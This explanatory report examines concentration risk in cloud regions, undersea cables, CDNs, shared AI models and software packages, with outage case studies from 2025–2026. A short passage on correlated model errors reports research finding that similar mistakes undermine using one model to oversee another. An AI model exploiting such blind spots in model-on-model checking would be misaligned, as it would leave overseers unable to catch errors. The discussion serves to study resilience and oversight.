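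The October 2025 outage and the strikes called for opposite responses from customers. During the outage in Northern Virginia, running machines survived but new ones would not start, so leaving workloads where they were was often safest. After the strikes in the Gulf, customers had to start machines elsewhere, which requires a working control plane at the destination. A plan that covers only one of these failures can be useless in the other. An attacker can also strike the same region again, as happened in the Gulf a few weeks later.

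### What the outages cost

Insurers produce the most specific estimates of loss, but these cover only what policies may pay. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, put insured losses from the AWS outage at between 38 and 581 million dollars. The most likely figure was about 40 million, according to Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025). CyberCube used the same exposure model to estimate that 70,000 organisations were affected, according to Asia Insurance Post's *Insurance loss estimated for outage at AWS* (2025). At 40 million dollars, the average insured loss would be less than 600 dollars per affected organisation. CyberCube expected the quick recovery and possible refunds from Amazon to limit claims.

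Estimates for the Microsoft outage vary almost as widely, as Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, reports:

| Source of estimate | Insured loss from the Microsoft outage |
|---|---|
| CyberCube | most likely under $100 million, at most $350 million |
| Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency | $300–500 million |
| Acrisure, an insurance broker | $700 million |

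These are forecasts made within days of the event, not totals of claims paid. Much of the uncertainty comes from the terms of the policies, which often cover outages only after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours. A company that lost its database for three hours in October 2025 would have received nothing under such a policy. The Microsoft outage lasted well beyond the waiting period, but customers can claim only if their policies also cover accidental failures at an outside provider. They must then prove that they lost income, and an office that answers its email a day late may lose a day's work but no sales. Hinton (2026), in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*, identifies proof of lost income as a decisive question for claims.

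Total losses must be larger than insured ones, but the available figures are rougher. Haranas cites a survey by the Uptime Institute in which 57 percent of operators said their latest major outage cost more than 100,000 dollars. He also cites an estimate by New Relic, a monitoring company, that a high-impact outage costs a business 1.85 million dollars an hour on average. That average can't be applied to every organisation on the list, because most were probably much smaller than those behind New Relic's figure, and many lost only part of their service for part of the day. Applying it to all 70,000 organisations for 14.5 hours would put the cost of the AWS outage at almost 1.9 trillion dollars, about a third of what Bloomberg Economics expects a year-long blockade of Taiwan to cost.

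Anecdotes are even weaker evidence. Bob Venero, the head of an IT company that works with Microsoft, told CRN that customers had lost "millions and millions of dollars" in the November outage. His claim is plausible but too vague to indicate whether the total was closer to $50 million or $5 billion.

### How often large clouds fail

AWS promises a public report when an event has broad and significant effects and, for example, a large share of control-plane requests fail or a site loses all power (AWS). It has published such reports on at least five events in Northern Virginia since 2015, including those of 2021 and 2025. In 2015 a DynamoDB failure spread to other services (AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*). In 2017 an engineer's mistyped command removed too many storage servers (AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*). In 2024 a fault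 in one internal unit of a data-streaming service disrupted several other services (AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event*).

The table adds incidents at Microsoft and Google. It draws on the providers' own accounts, including Microsoft's *Azure status history* and Google Cloud's report on the Dutch failure (2026). It also uses coverage by the network monitor ThousandEyes, ITPro (*The Microsoft Azure outage explained*) and w.media (*Microsoft Azure outage*, 2026).

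| Date | Service and place | What went wrong | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | AWS, Northern Virginia | Fault in an internal data-streaming unit | 6 h 52 min |
| 20 October 2025 | AWS, Northern Virginia | Empty DNS record | 14 h 32 min |
| 29 October 2025 | Microsoft Azure, several regions | Configuration error | 8 h |
| 2 April 2026 | Microsoft 365, worldwide | Local infrastructure fault | just over 1 h |
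| 15 July 2026 | Google, one Dutch zone | Voltage drop of 3 milliseconds, then cooling failure | 14 h 55 min |
| 23 July 2026 | Microsoft, western United States | Maintenance software removed network routes | several hours |
| 30 September 2026 | Azure networking, several regions | Some gateways could not fetch settings from the control plane | 5 h 45 min |
| 20 October 2026 | Google, London | Power failure | 6 h 8 min |
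| 12 November 2026 | Microsoft 365, worldwide | Hidden software defect | 23 h 50 min |

Most of these outages lasted between five and fifteen hours. The list omits shorter incidents and the drone strikes, which have no single duration, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. It does suggest that the three providers together will have several large incidents a year, though any one customer will be unaffected by most of them.

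Durations are also less exact than they look. Google Cloud lists the Dutch failure at 12 hours and 28 minutes on its status page, almost two and a half hours less than in its later report. CyberCube counted about 18 hours of severe disruption in the Microsoft outage and roughly 38 hours in total. A single figure does not show how many customers were without service at any moment. In London, about 45 percent of installations of Looker, a data-analysis product, stopped responding at first. Restarts cut this to 15 percent within two hours, but it then rose to 35 percent.

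Recovering from physical damage can take longer. In 2023, water leaked from a cooling pipe into a battery room at a Paris data centre that Google used, starting a fire. According to Google Cloud (2023), the incident lasted a little over 27 hours.

### Do clouds fail less often than the systems they replaced?

Defenders of large clouds argue that companies ran their own servers less reliably than cloud providers do, so concentration has replaced many small failures with a few shared ones. This is plausible because large providers can afford specialists, spare equipment and round-the-clock monitoring that small firms cannot.

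In-house systems fail too. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that in the same week as the Microsoft outage, a software bug in JPMorgan Chase's own systems kept customers from logging in or moving money for much of a day. The American air traffic authority stopped flights nationwide after a fault in its telecommunications network, and airlines cancelled 12,462 flights. But Kerravala chose that week because so much had failed, so it cannot show which kind of system fails more often. Both cases also show that some in-house systems are shared points of failure. Chase's bug affected customers of other banks who were sending money to or from Chase.

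An AWS customer in Northern Virginia that lost service for the whole of both the 2024 and 2025 outages would have been down for about 21 hours in two years, or 0.12 percent of the time. A company running its own servers would have roughly matched that with 10.5 hours of downtime a year. The 21-hour figure overstates the downtime of most AWS customers in those two outages, but it leaves out all smaller incidents. A fair test would compare similar companies running similar software in the cloud and on their own servers, and count partial failures the same way for both.

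Even if clouds are more reliable on average, society may lose more from their failures. Suppose that 1,000 companies run their own servers and each is down for 20 hours a year, at random times. On average, two or three companies are down at any moment. If they all move to one cloud that is down for five hours a year, each company has a quarter as much downtime, but all 1,000 are down at once. Total losses rise only if an hour of downtime costs each company more than four times as much when all are down as when it is down alone.

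Whether a shared failure does more harm than a separate one depends on what customers can do instead. If one bank's app fails, a shopper can pay with another bank's card, but if every bank's app fails at once, the shop may lose the sale. A firm whose email is merely delayed may be no worse off in a shared outage than in one of its own, and may even be better off, because its clients know about the outage and make allowances.

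Shared software also lets a provider correct a fault everywhere at once. After the October 2025 outage, AWS switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could be repaired, and Google began checking generator controllers at similar sites after the London incident. Separate companies would have learned much more slowly from one another's mistakes. But Microsoft's July fix also reached all its gateways, and its defect was in place around the world for months before anyone noticed.

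## Where do networks create shared points of failure?

A working cloud region is useless to customers whose requests can't reach it. Thousands of companies own the networks that carry those requests, but many of them use the same cable routes, and many websites rely on the same few companies to receive and filter their traffic.

### From the user to the data centre

Suppose a student in Karachi asks a chatbot a question, and the chatbot's model runs in Frankfurt. The request first crosses an *access network*, the mobile or broadband network of the student's internet provider. The provider passes it to other networks, often at an *internet exchange point*, a site where many networks connect and exchange traffic directly. Long-distance fibre carries the request to a landing station on the coast, a submarine cable carries it towards Europe, and more fibre on land carries it to the data centre.

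On the way, the request may pass through a *content delivery network* (CDN), a set of machines in many cities that handle requests for websites. They keep copies of pages and images close to users and filter out attacks. Stored copies are little help for a chatbot, which writes a new answer each time, but AI companies can still use a CDN to filter out attacks.

Two systems direct the traffic. DNS, the name-lookup system where the AWS outage of October 2025 began, supplies the destination's address, and the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) finds a route to it. Each network uses BGP to announce which blocks of addresses, called *prefixes*, it can reach, and routers store these announcements in tables. A router that has no route to an address drops the data, according to the software company ManageEngine. When a cable breaks, routers remove the routes that used it and switch to others, usually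 automatically and within minutes.

A mistake in either system can cut off a working server. In May 2026, while the registry for Germany's .de names was replacing the cryptographic keys that show DNS answers are genuine, its system began producing invalid signatures. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) reports that DNS servers around the world that check signatures then rejected every request for a .de website. The websites were still running, but many users' browsers could not get an address for them.

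### Cables on the same route

Submarine cables carry almost all data between continents, and they break often. Scientific American's *Iran's cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet* reports that there are 150 to 200 faults a year and that fishing gear and ships' anchors cause 70 to 80 percent of them. Only about 1 percent of the damage is intentional, according to industry figures that the law firm Steptoe cites.

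Most cable faults do little harm because operators can use spare capacity on other cables. When two cables broke in the Baltic Sea in November 2024, Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest CDNs, saw little effect on traffic. Places with few cables fare worse. In June 2026, a single fibre cut near Saint Lucia stopped nearly all traffic from one of the island's largest providers for most of a day. Ohlsen found that the country's total traffic fell by about 60 percent.

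One of Pakistan's seven submarine cables, SMW5, failed 11 kilometres offshore on 18 November 2026. Operators moved traffic to other cables, but web traffic still fell by up to 36 percent in the following days, according to Cloudflare data in Faisal (2026), *Pakistan's Internet Back to Normal as PTA Restores Faulty SMW5 Undersea Cable*. If the seven cables had equal capacity, losing one would remove only 14 percent of the total. SMW5 may have carried more than its share, or its operator's customers may have had trouble getting space on the other two operators' cables.

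Several cables can also fail together if they share a corridor. In September 2025 four cables broke in the Red Sea near Jeddah, probably because a ship dragged its anchor across them. Measurements in *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (Madory, 2025) show that the two main operators in the United Arab Emirates each lost two of the international carriers connecting them to the rest of the internet, and that a network in Yemen fell back on a satellite link. They also show that connections between AWS's regions in Mumbai and Frankfurt slowed down for days, and that some Google and Microsoft routes slowed down too. Evidently, even hyperscalers with their own global networks depend on the same cables as other operators.

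Yet total traffic in the affected countries changed only slightly, because other large cables along the same route, including SMW5, AAE-1 and PEACE, survived. Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic without interruption, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025). Because the surviving cables also run through the Red Sea, an accident in a different spot could have done much more damage.

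Estimates of how much traffic crosses the Red Sea differ widely. Steptoe puts it at 17 percent of global data traffic, and Cochrane (2026), in *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet*, at about 30 percent. TeleGeography puts it at about 3 percent of global international demand and 10 percent of traffic between regions, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). TeleGeography's figures are probably the most reliable, since the research firm specialises in tracking cable capacity. They are also compatible with Steptoe's claim that the route carries 90 percent of communications between Europe and Asia, because those communications would be only a small part of the world's traffic.

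### Repair ships and permits

To repair a cable, a ship finds the break, lifts the damaged part, splices in a new section and lowers the cable again. It may have to hold its position for days. Scientific American counts around 60 ships that lay or maintain cables, and fewer than 20 of them do only repairs. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) puts the number equipped for repairs at about 22.

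Cable repair ships are not always where the faults are. If 200 faults a year were spread evenly across 22 ships, each ship would average one repair every 40 days, which it could easily manage. But Mike Constable, a cable consultant, told Scientific American that a couple of repair ships in the Pacific make just two repairs a year while other regions are much busier. The fleet is also ageing, and nearly two-thirds of the maintenance ships will be close to the end of their service life by 2040.

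Repair times depend heavily on where the fault is. The table uses The Express Tribune's *PTA fixes submarine cable fault as internet connectivity returns to normal* (2026), Telecompaper's *WACS subsea cable completes repairs*, and Nikolich and Gallo's account of Vietnam. The Red Sea figures come from Mauldin's analysis for TeleGeography, *Navigating Hostile Waters* (2026).

| Fault | Time to repair |
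|---|---|
| SMW5 off Pakistan, July 2026 | about 2 days |
| SMW5 off Pakistan, November 2026 | 10 days |
| West African cable WACS, October 2026 | 18 days |
| Three Red Sea cables, 2024 | 6 months |
| Four Red Sea cables, September 2025 | 5 months for three of them; the fourth was still out in March 2026 |
| Five Vietnamese cables, early 2023 | 9 months until all were working |

Splicing an undersea cable takes as long in the Red Sea as off Pakistan, and Mauldin blames the longer Red Sea repairs on attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement and restrictions on repair permits. Even in peacetime, permission to enter a country's waters can take a month or more. The owner of a repair ship also has to agree to send it. Repairs in much of the Pacific depend on three operators. One is mostly owned by a Chinese state company, and Nikolich and Gallo warn that it could refuse to send its ships in a conflict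 over Taiwan.

### The Gulf in 2026

The Iran war has threatened the cables in the Gulf, but there is little sign of damage. Cochrane wrote in late May that no cable in the Strait of Hormuz had been damaged. Iran announced that month that it would charge fees on the cables, and in October an official of its Revolutionary Guards said it could target seven of them. Two Iranian security officials told Reuters that there were detailed plans for attacks, and one said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. In November, ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) described at least four vessels that had slowed, circled and switched off their tracking systems near important cables.

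Cable cuts in the strait would mainly hurt the Gulf states, since less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through it. Those states also have land connections, though Mauldin doubts that they could carry all the traffic. The cables lie close together because their owners kept them in Omani waters. The Emirati company e-Marine handles repairs in the Gulf, but only one of its five ships was there in March. If all seven cables broke, each repair took two weeks and the strait was closed to other ships, that ship would need 14 weeks to fix them all, even if nobody interfered.

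There is only weak evidence that repairs in the Gulf have already stopped. The National (2026) quoted the maritime data company Windward as saying that Alcatel Submarine Networks had paused all its repairs in the region, but Alcatel had not replied to the newspaper. Windward's own page, *Gulf Subsea Cable Repairs Pause as Iran Demands 'Protection Fees'*, does not name Alcatel and refers to notices from firms that lay cables. According to The Maritime Executive, Alcatel declared in March that the war prevented it from laying the 2Africa cable in the Gulf. That delays an alternative route but doesn't show that e-Marine had stopped repairing existing cables.

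Attacking coastal landing stations with drones may be easier than attacking cables with ships. Constable points out that drones can reach the stations, and that Iran could hit them without risking cables that serve its own networks.

### The Cloudflare failure of November 2025

CDNs create a different kind of shared dependence, because a single company's software handles requests for a large number of otherwise unrelated websites. The trade site BTW Media estimates that Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 affected up to a fifth of web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a file that lists the traits, or features, that its software uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. Cloudflare made a new version every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because bots change their tactics quickly. The failure developed as follows:

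1. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the access rights on a database, which made a second set of tables visible.
2. The query that builds the file did not specify which set to use, so it began to return duplicate entries.
3. The file, which normally held about 60 features, now held more than 200, the most that the software could accept.
4. The software had no instructions for dealing with the excess. It crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

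The first errors appeared at 11:28. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so at first the network received both good and bad versions of the file and kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, especially since Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down as well. Engineers stopped sending out bad files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

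Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel during much of the failure, so they would have struggled to redirect their traffic away from Cloudflare. Some customers still used an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used this score to block bots turned real people away.

### The withdrawn prefixes of February 2026

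Some customers bring their own IP prefixes to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet through BGP. Removing a prefix when a customer left was a manual job, and Cloudflare wanted to automate it as part of Code Orange: Fail Small, a project to make its network more reliable. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the new cleanup program was supposed to request a list of the prefixes awaiting deletion. But its request left the value of the pending-deletion setting empty, so Cloudflare's address system returned every customer prefix, and the program began to delete them all.

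The program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours. Many customers could restore their own routes through the control panel, but the program had also erased settings for about 300 prefixes, which engineers had to repair. Cloudflare gives the duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, though its timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, comes to an hour less. Haranas adds that affected companies may not have realised the fault was at Cloudflare, which made it harder to diagnose.

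Cloudflare's tests had covered customers' actions but not those the software might take by itself. By May, the company had announced that the Fail Small programme was complete.

### Why rerouting helps with one failure and not the other

When a cable is cut, the machines at both ends still work, and traffic can reach them by other paths, limited mainly by spare capacity and the extra distance. ThousandEyes (2025) found that in the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, the network paths worked but the machines failed to process requests correctly. A request that took another route would have reached another Cloudflare machine with the same bad file. Having hundreds of separate sites gave no protection, because they shared nearly all of the risk.

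Rerouting did not help in February either, because routers had no route to the prefixes Cloudflare had withdrawn. The damage was smaller because the program withdrew the prefixes one at a time, which gave engineers time to notice. Cloudflare could similarly limit the damage from a bad configuration file by testing each new file on a few machines first, but its defences would then react more slowly to new bots.

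Software is much quicker to repair than a cable. Cloudflare restored most traffic about three hours after the first errors, while three of the Red Sea cables were out for five months. But the Cloudflare outage made many websites unavailable, whereas most Red Sea traffic only slowed down.

### What AI users and developers lose

For a chatbot user, a longer route hardly matters. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a detour of 10,000 kilometres adds a tenth of a second to the round trip, while the model may need several seconds to write its answer. Text also uses little bandwidth. A congested link is worse, because it loses data that the sender then has to send again.

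A CDN failure can cut users off from an AI service entirely. ThousandEyes lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected by Cloudflare's November 2025 failure. Nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that the two companies' accelerators stopped working, but customers whose requests ended at an error page could not use the models. Similarly, if cables failed, Gulf data centres that serve foreign customers could lose much of their business while all their machines were still running.

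Training inside one site is much less exposed to outside network failures. The accelerators exchange data over the building's own network, so training can continue without an outside connection if the training data and saved copies of the model are also stored there. Engineers might lose the ability to monitor it, and it could still stop if it relied on a login or name-lookup service elsewhere.

Training a model across several sites depends on the links between them, because the sites must regularly combine their updates to the model. Suppose they exchange updates for a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 16 trillion bits, after every 20 seconds of computing. A link that carries 10 trillion bits a second takes 1.6 seconds to transfer them. If a cut leaves a tenth of that capacity, the exchange takes 16 seconds, each round takes 36 seconds instead of 21.6, and training runs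 at 60 percent of its former speed. If the link fails completely, the sites must wait, or one of them can continue alone from the last saved copy with fewer accelerators. Developers could reduce this dependence by combining updates less often, but the model might then learn less from the same amount of computing. A submarine cable cut would rarely cause such a stall, since sites that train a model together are usually close enough to connect over land.

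## What is exposed when many users share the same models and software interfaces?

Organisations that use different cloud providers and networks may still run the same software and query the same model. A fault in that software or model, or a decision by the company that controls it, can affect all of them on the same day.

### What switching requires

CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, is the software layer closest to the chips. Most AI developers write little CUDA code themselves and instead use PyTorch, a free framework that turns general instructions into programs for a particular chip. PyTorch also runs on AMD's accelerators and Google's TPUs, so a team that uses only its standard operations can probably move a model to another chip in days or weeks. Companies that have written their own kernels (short programs that make one operation as fast as possible on one kind of chip) may need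 months to rewrite them and check that the model still gives the same answers.

That check is difficult even for a large developer. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so losing one type would not stop Claude completely. But *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced weeks of poorer answers in August and September 2025 to three faults, two of them on Anthropic's TPU servers.

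Switching an application to another model's API can take minutes because many providers accept the same request format, but checking that the new model does the job takes longer. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, advises companies to test a backup on their real prompts and to check its tool use, safety rules, speed, cost and where it stores data. This testing could easily take weeks for a product that gives legal or medical answers, so a backup is useful in an emergency only if the company has already tested it.

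An API can also keep working while its answers get worse. *The AI Resilience Gap* calls this silent degradation and says one cause is a provider changing the underlying model. Software that only checks whether the model responds would not detect the problem.

Open-source components connect the application to the model. They are free packages that programmers download instead of writing the code themselves. Replacing a bad version takes minutes once somebody knows it is there. But packages often install other packages automatically, so a company may be running a component that none of its programmers chose.

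### The Claude outages of August 2026

Anthropic's models failed repeatedly in August 2026, and Haranas ranks these outages among the ten biggest cloud outages of the year. The longest on record degraded several models for 7 hours and 8 minutes on 5 August, according to Pulsetic's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026). Logins failed for over an hour on 4 August (IsDown, *Elevated errors across many models*, 2026) and for 39 minutes on 16 August (IsDown, *Service disruption on Claude services*, 2026). Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists the 24 August incident at 3 hours and 24 minutes, but Anthropic's own note lists the errors at 2 hours and 46 minutes.

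Anthropic rarely explained these failures in public. On 28 August, however, it blamed an upstream cloud provider for trouble with two products, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. OpenAI described a similar case in more detail. On 23 July, a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. After an initial recovery, the provider's automatic defences against attack caused a second disruption. OpenAI (2026) does not name the provider, but the date and description match Microsoft's failure in the western United States.

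Over the 90 days to early September, the providers' status pages showed these levels of service:

| Service | Time available | Equivalent downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| Claude API | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| Claude website | 99.4% | 13 hours |

Notebookcheck notes that these figures are averages across all models and customers, so individual users may have had much more or less downtime. Claude's problems also predate August. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that Claude accounted for 39 of 51 days of major AI disruption in early 2026, and ChatGPT for two. It attributes Claude's record to rapid growth, which is a different problem from dependence on a fragile supplier.

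### The morning three chatbots failed together

On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok (the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI) all had service problems at the same time. The times below are in UTC and come from the providers' status pages and statements, as reported by Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Notebookcheck and Tauschek.

| Service | Start | End | Provider's explanation |
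|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | shortly after 17:00 | Outage at the Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | Routing error |

A shared data centre could explain the first two failures. In May, Anthropic had agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" but did not name them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic has not mentioned Memphis, and one Claude model had already had a separate 19-minute failure almost an hour earlier. The Memphis outage is the most likely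 cause of Claude's main failure, but nobody has confirmed it.

ChatGPT failed more than an hour later. OpenAI blamed a routing error and applied a fix at about 15:17. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports a suggestion on X that people who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. Users do switch services this way. Runtime's *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability* quotes a start-up executive who worried about Claude outages pushing people back to ChatGPT twice a week. But Claude and Grok were still down when OpenAI applied its fix, so the fix should not have helped much if displaced users had been the whole problem. Extra traffic may still have exposed the routing error or contributed to a later period of errors.

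Notebookcheck found no incident in Microsoft's records at the company's data centres in the eastern United States, which some coverage had blamed for the outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports no major incident at AWS or Cloudflare. The status pages therefore don't establish that the three outages had a common cause or that one led to another.

The Claude and ChatGPT outages on 3 September overlapped for about an hour and a half, which could be a coincidence but would be an unusual one. If the Claude website is down 0.6 percent of the time and ChatGPT 0.36 percent, independent failures would overlap for about three minutes every 90 days, and would take about eight years to add up to an hour and a half. This calculation probably overstates how unusual the overlap was, because outages are more likely at busy times of day, when demand for both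 services is high.

Automatic retries could start a real cascade. If a fraction p of attempts fail and each program tries up to n times, the average number of attempts per request is

(1 − pⁿ) ÷ (1 − p)

When half of attempts fail and each request is tried at most four times, a service receives almost 1.9 times its normal traffic. When 90 percent fail, it receives 3.4 times its normal traffic. Tauschek recommends limiting retries, and also saving checkpoints for AI agents, because one failed request can interrupt a long job that has already changed files or records.

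### Flaws in shared software

In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, software that lets programs in containers use GPUs. Containers are isolated environments that let several customers share a machine. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) explains that the flaw could let one customer's container take control of the whole machine and reach other customers' data and models. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives it a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. According to Dataconomy, Wiz estimated that about 37 percent of cloud environments were susceptible.

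That share measures how widely the software was used and is only weak evidence of actual harm. The risk was greatest for cloud services that ran different customers' containers on shared machines, and lower for companies that ran only their own code. The American cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation on 18 July, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). Nvidia released a corrected version that month, but each operator still had to install it.

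LiteLLM is a free package that gives programmers one interface to hundreds of language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords and access keys. They had obtained the credentials they needed by compromising Trivy, a tool that programmers use to find security flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

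The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available only briefly, but accounts differ on how long. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. A warning to British health organisations (NHS England, 2026) says almost three hours passed between upload and quarantine, and a Google investigation found that some of Google's users could have installed a malicious version over a period of more than six hours. Another 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88 percent of them were not restricted to a safe version, so a programmer could have installed the malicious code without choosing LiteLLM.

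The number of victims is uncertain. The security company CloudSEK linked stolen files to more than 2,500 organisations, but CyberExperts (2026) stresses that these are possible exposures and that the files relate to the wider campaign as well as LiteLLM. The download count is also unreliable as a measure of victims, since automated systems may download the same package many times a day. Even after the package was removed, organisations had to replace every password and key the code might have copied, including those for their model providers.

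Companies often use LiteLLM to avoid depending on a single model. Those that installed the compromised versions gave attackers a way to steal the API keys for all of their models.

### When different organisations make the same mistakes

Sharing a model can do harm even when it works as intended. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that each choose between their own recruiters and a shared algorithm for ranking job candidates. They proved that the algorithm can be more accurate than any one recruiter, and the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, even though both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it. The result holds under several standard models of ranking errors.

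In a simple example, two firms choose in random order, each hiring one of three candidates, only one of whom is outstanding. A recruiter ranks the candidates correctly half the time and at random otherwise. An algorithm ranks them correctly 70 percent of the time and at random otherwise, but gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

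| | Firm B uses a recruiter | Firm B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses a recruiter | A 45.8%, B 45.8% | A 40.8%, B 54.2% |
| Firm A uses the algorithm | A 54.2%, B 40.8% | A 45.0%, B 45.0% |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, they end up with 45.0 percent each, instead of the 45.8 percent they would get if both relied on their own recruiters. The second firm's recruiter may notice an outstanding candidate whom the first firm's recruiter overlooked, but if the algorithm overlooks her, both firms have the same bad ranking. If the algorithm were right more than 75 percent of the time, its accuracy would outweigh this effect and both firms would gain.

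A second model provides an independent check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random errors on a question with four options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with similar designs shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

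Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong answer is especially tempting, to people as well as models, or because the answer key is wrong. Even so, a company that uses one model to check another should expect to catch fewer errors than it would if the models erred independently. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 percent of four-option questions. If the errors were independent and random, both models would give the same wrong answer on about 0.33 percent of questions. If half of each model's errors were on the same questions and 60 percent of those matched, both would give the same wrong answer on 3 percent, and the check would miss nine times as many errors.

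### Financial firms that act alike

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead financial firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would amplify a shock. For example, many funds might use similar models to interpret the same bad news and sell the same shares. The price would fall, which might trigger more model-driven selling.

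Similarity matters because independent decisions partly cancel out. Suppose n firms each place orders with a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two firms' orders is ρ. The standard deviation of the average order is

s × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n]

With 100 firms, it is 0.1s if they are independent and 0.55s if their correlation is 0.3. Adding more firms would hardly reduce the higher figure.

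In August 2007, several hedge funds that traded by computer lost heavily within days, while the stock market as a whole moved little. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo argued that one or more funds had sold quickly and driven down the prices of shares that similar funds also held. The episode shows how similar strategies can spread losses, though those funds were not using language models.

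The evidence on language models is more mixed. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic trading experiments with AI agents in place of people. The agents relied more on their own information and copied the crowd less than people had, although they could be induced to follow it when told to maximise profit. This result eases concerns about herding, in which traders imitate each other, more than concerns about shared models, because agents that never imitate anyone will still act alike if they receive the same information and interpret it the same way.

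The damage this could do depends on how far firms let models act on their own. *The AI Resilience Gap* cites a 2024 survey in which around three-quarters of British financial firms used AI. Language models and similar general-purpose systems accounted for only about a sixth of uses, and few uses were fully autonomous. A person who has to approve each trade can break the pattern, unless that person routinely accepts the model's advice.

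### When a provider or government withdraws a model

Access can also end because somebody decides to end it. Notice in the cases below ranged from none to six months.

| Date | Decision | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority orders the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | None |
| June 2025 | Anthropic cuts most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude | Less than five days |
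| August 2025 | OpenAI removes its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT | None |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT again | About two weeks |
| February 2026 | President Trump orders US agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | None for most, six months for some |

Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had cut the company's access to Claude and said Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf found some capacity elsewhere and let customers use their own Claude accounts, so its product kept working. Two months later, Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service.

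Users may value a particular model even when its replacement scores higher on tests. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The order to US agencies followed Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and was unrelated to performance. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court.

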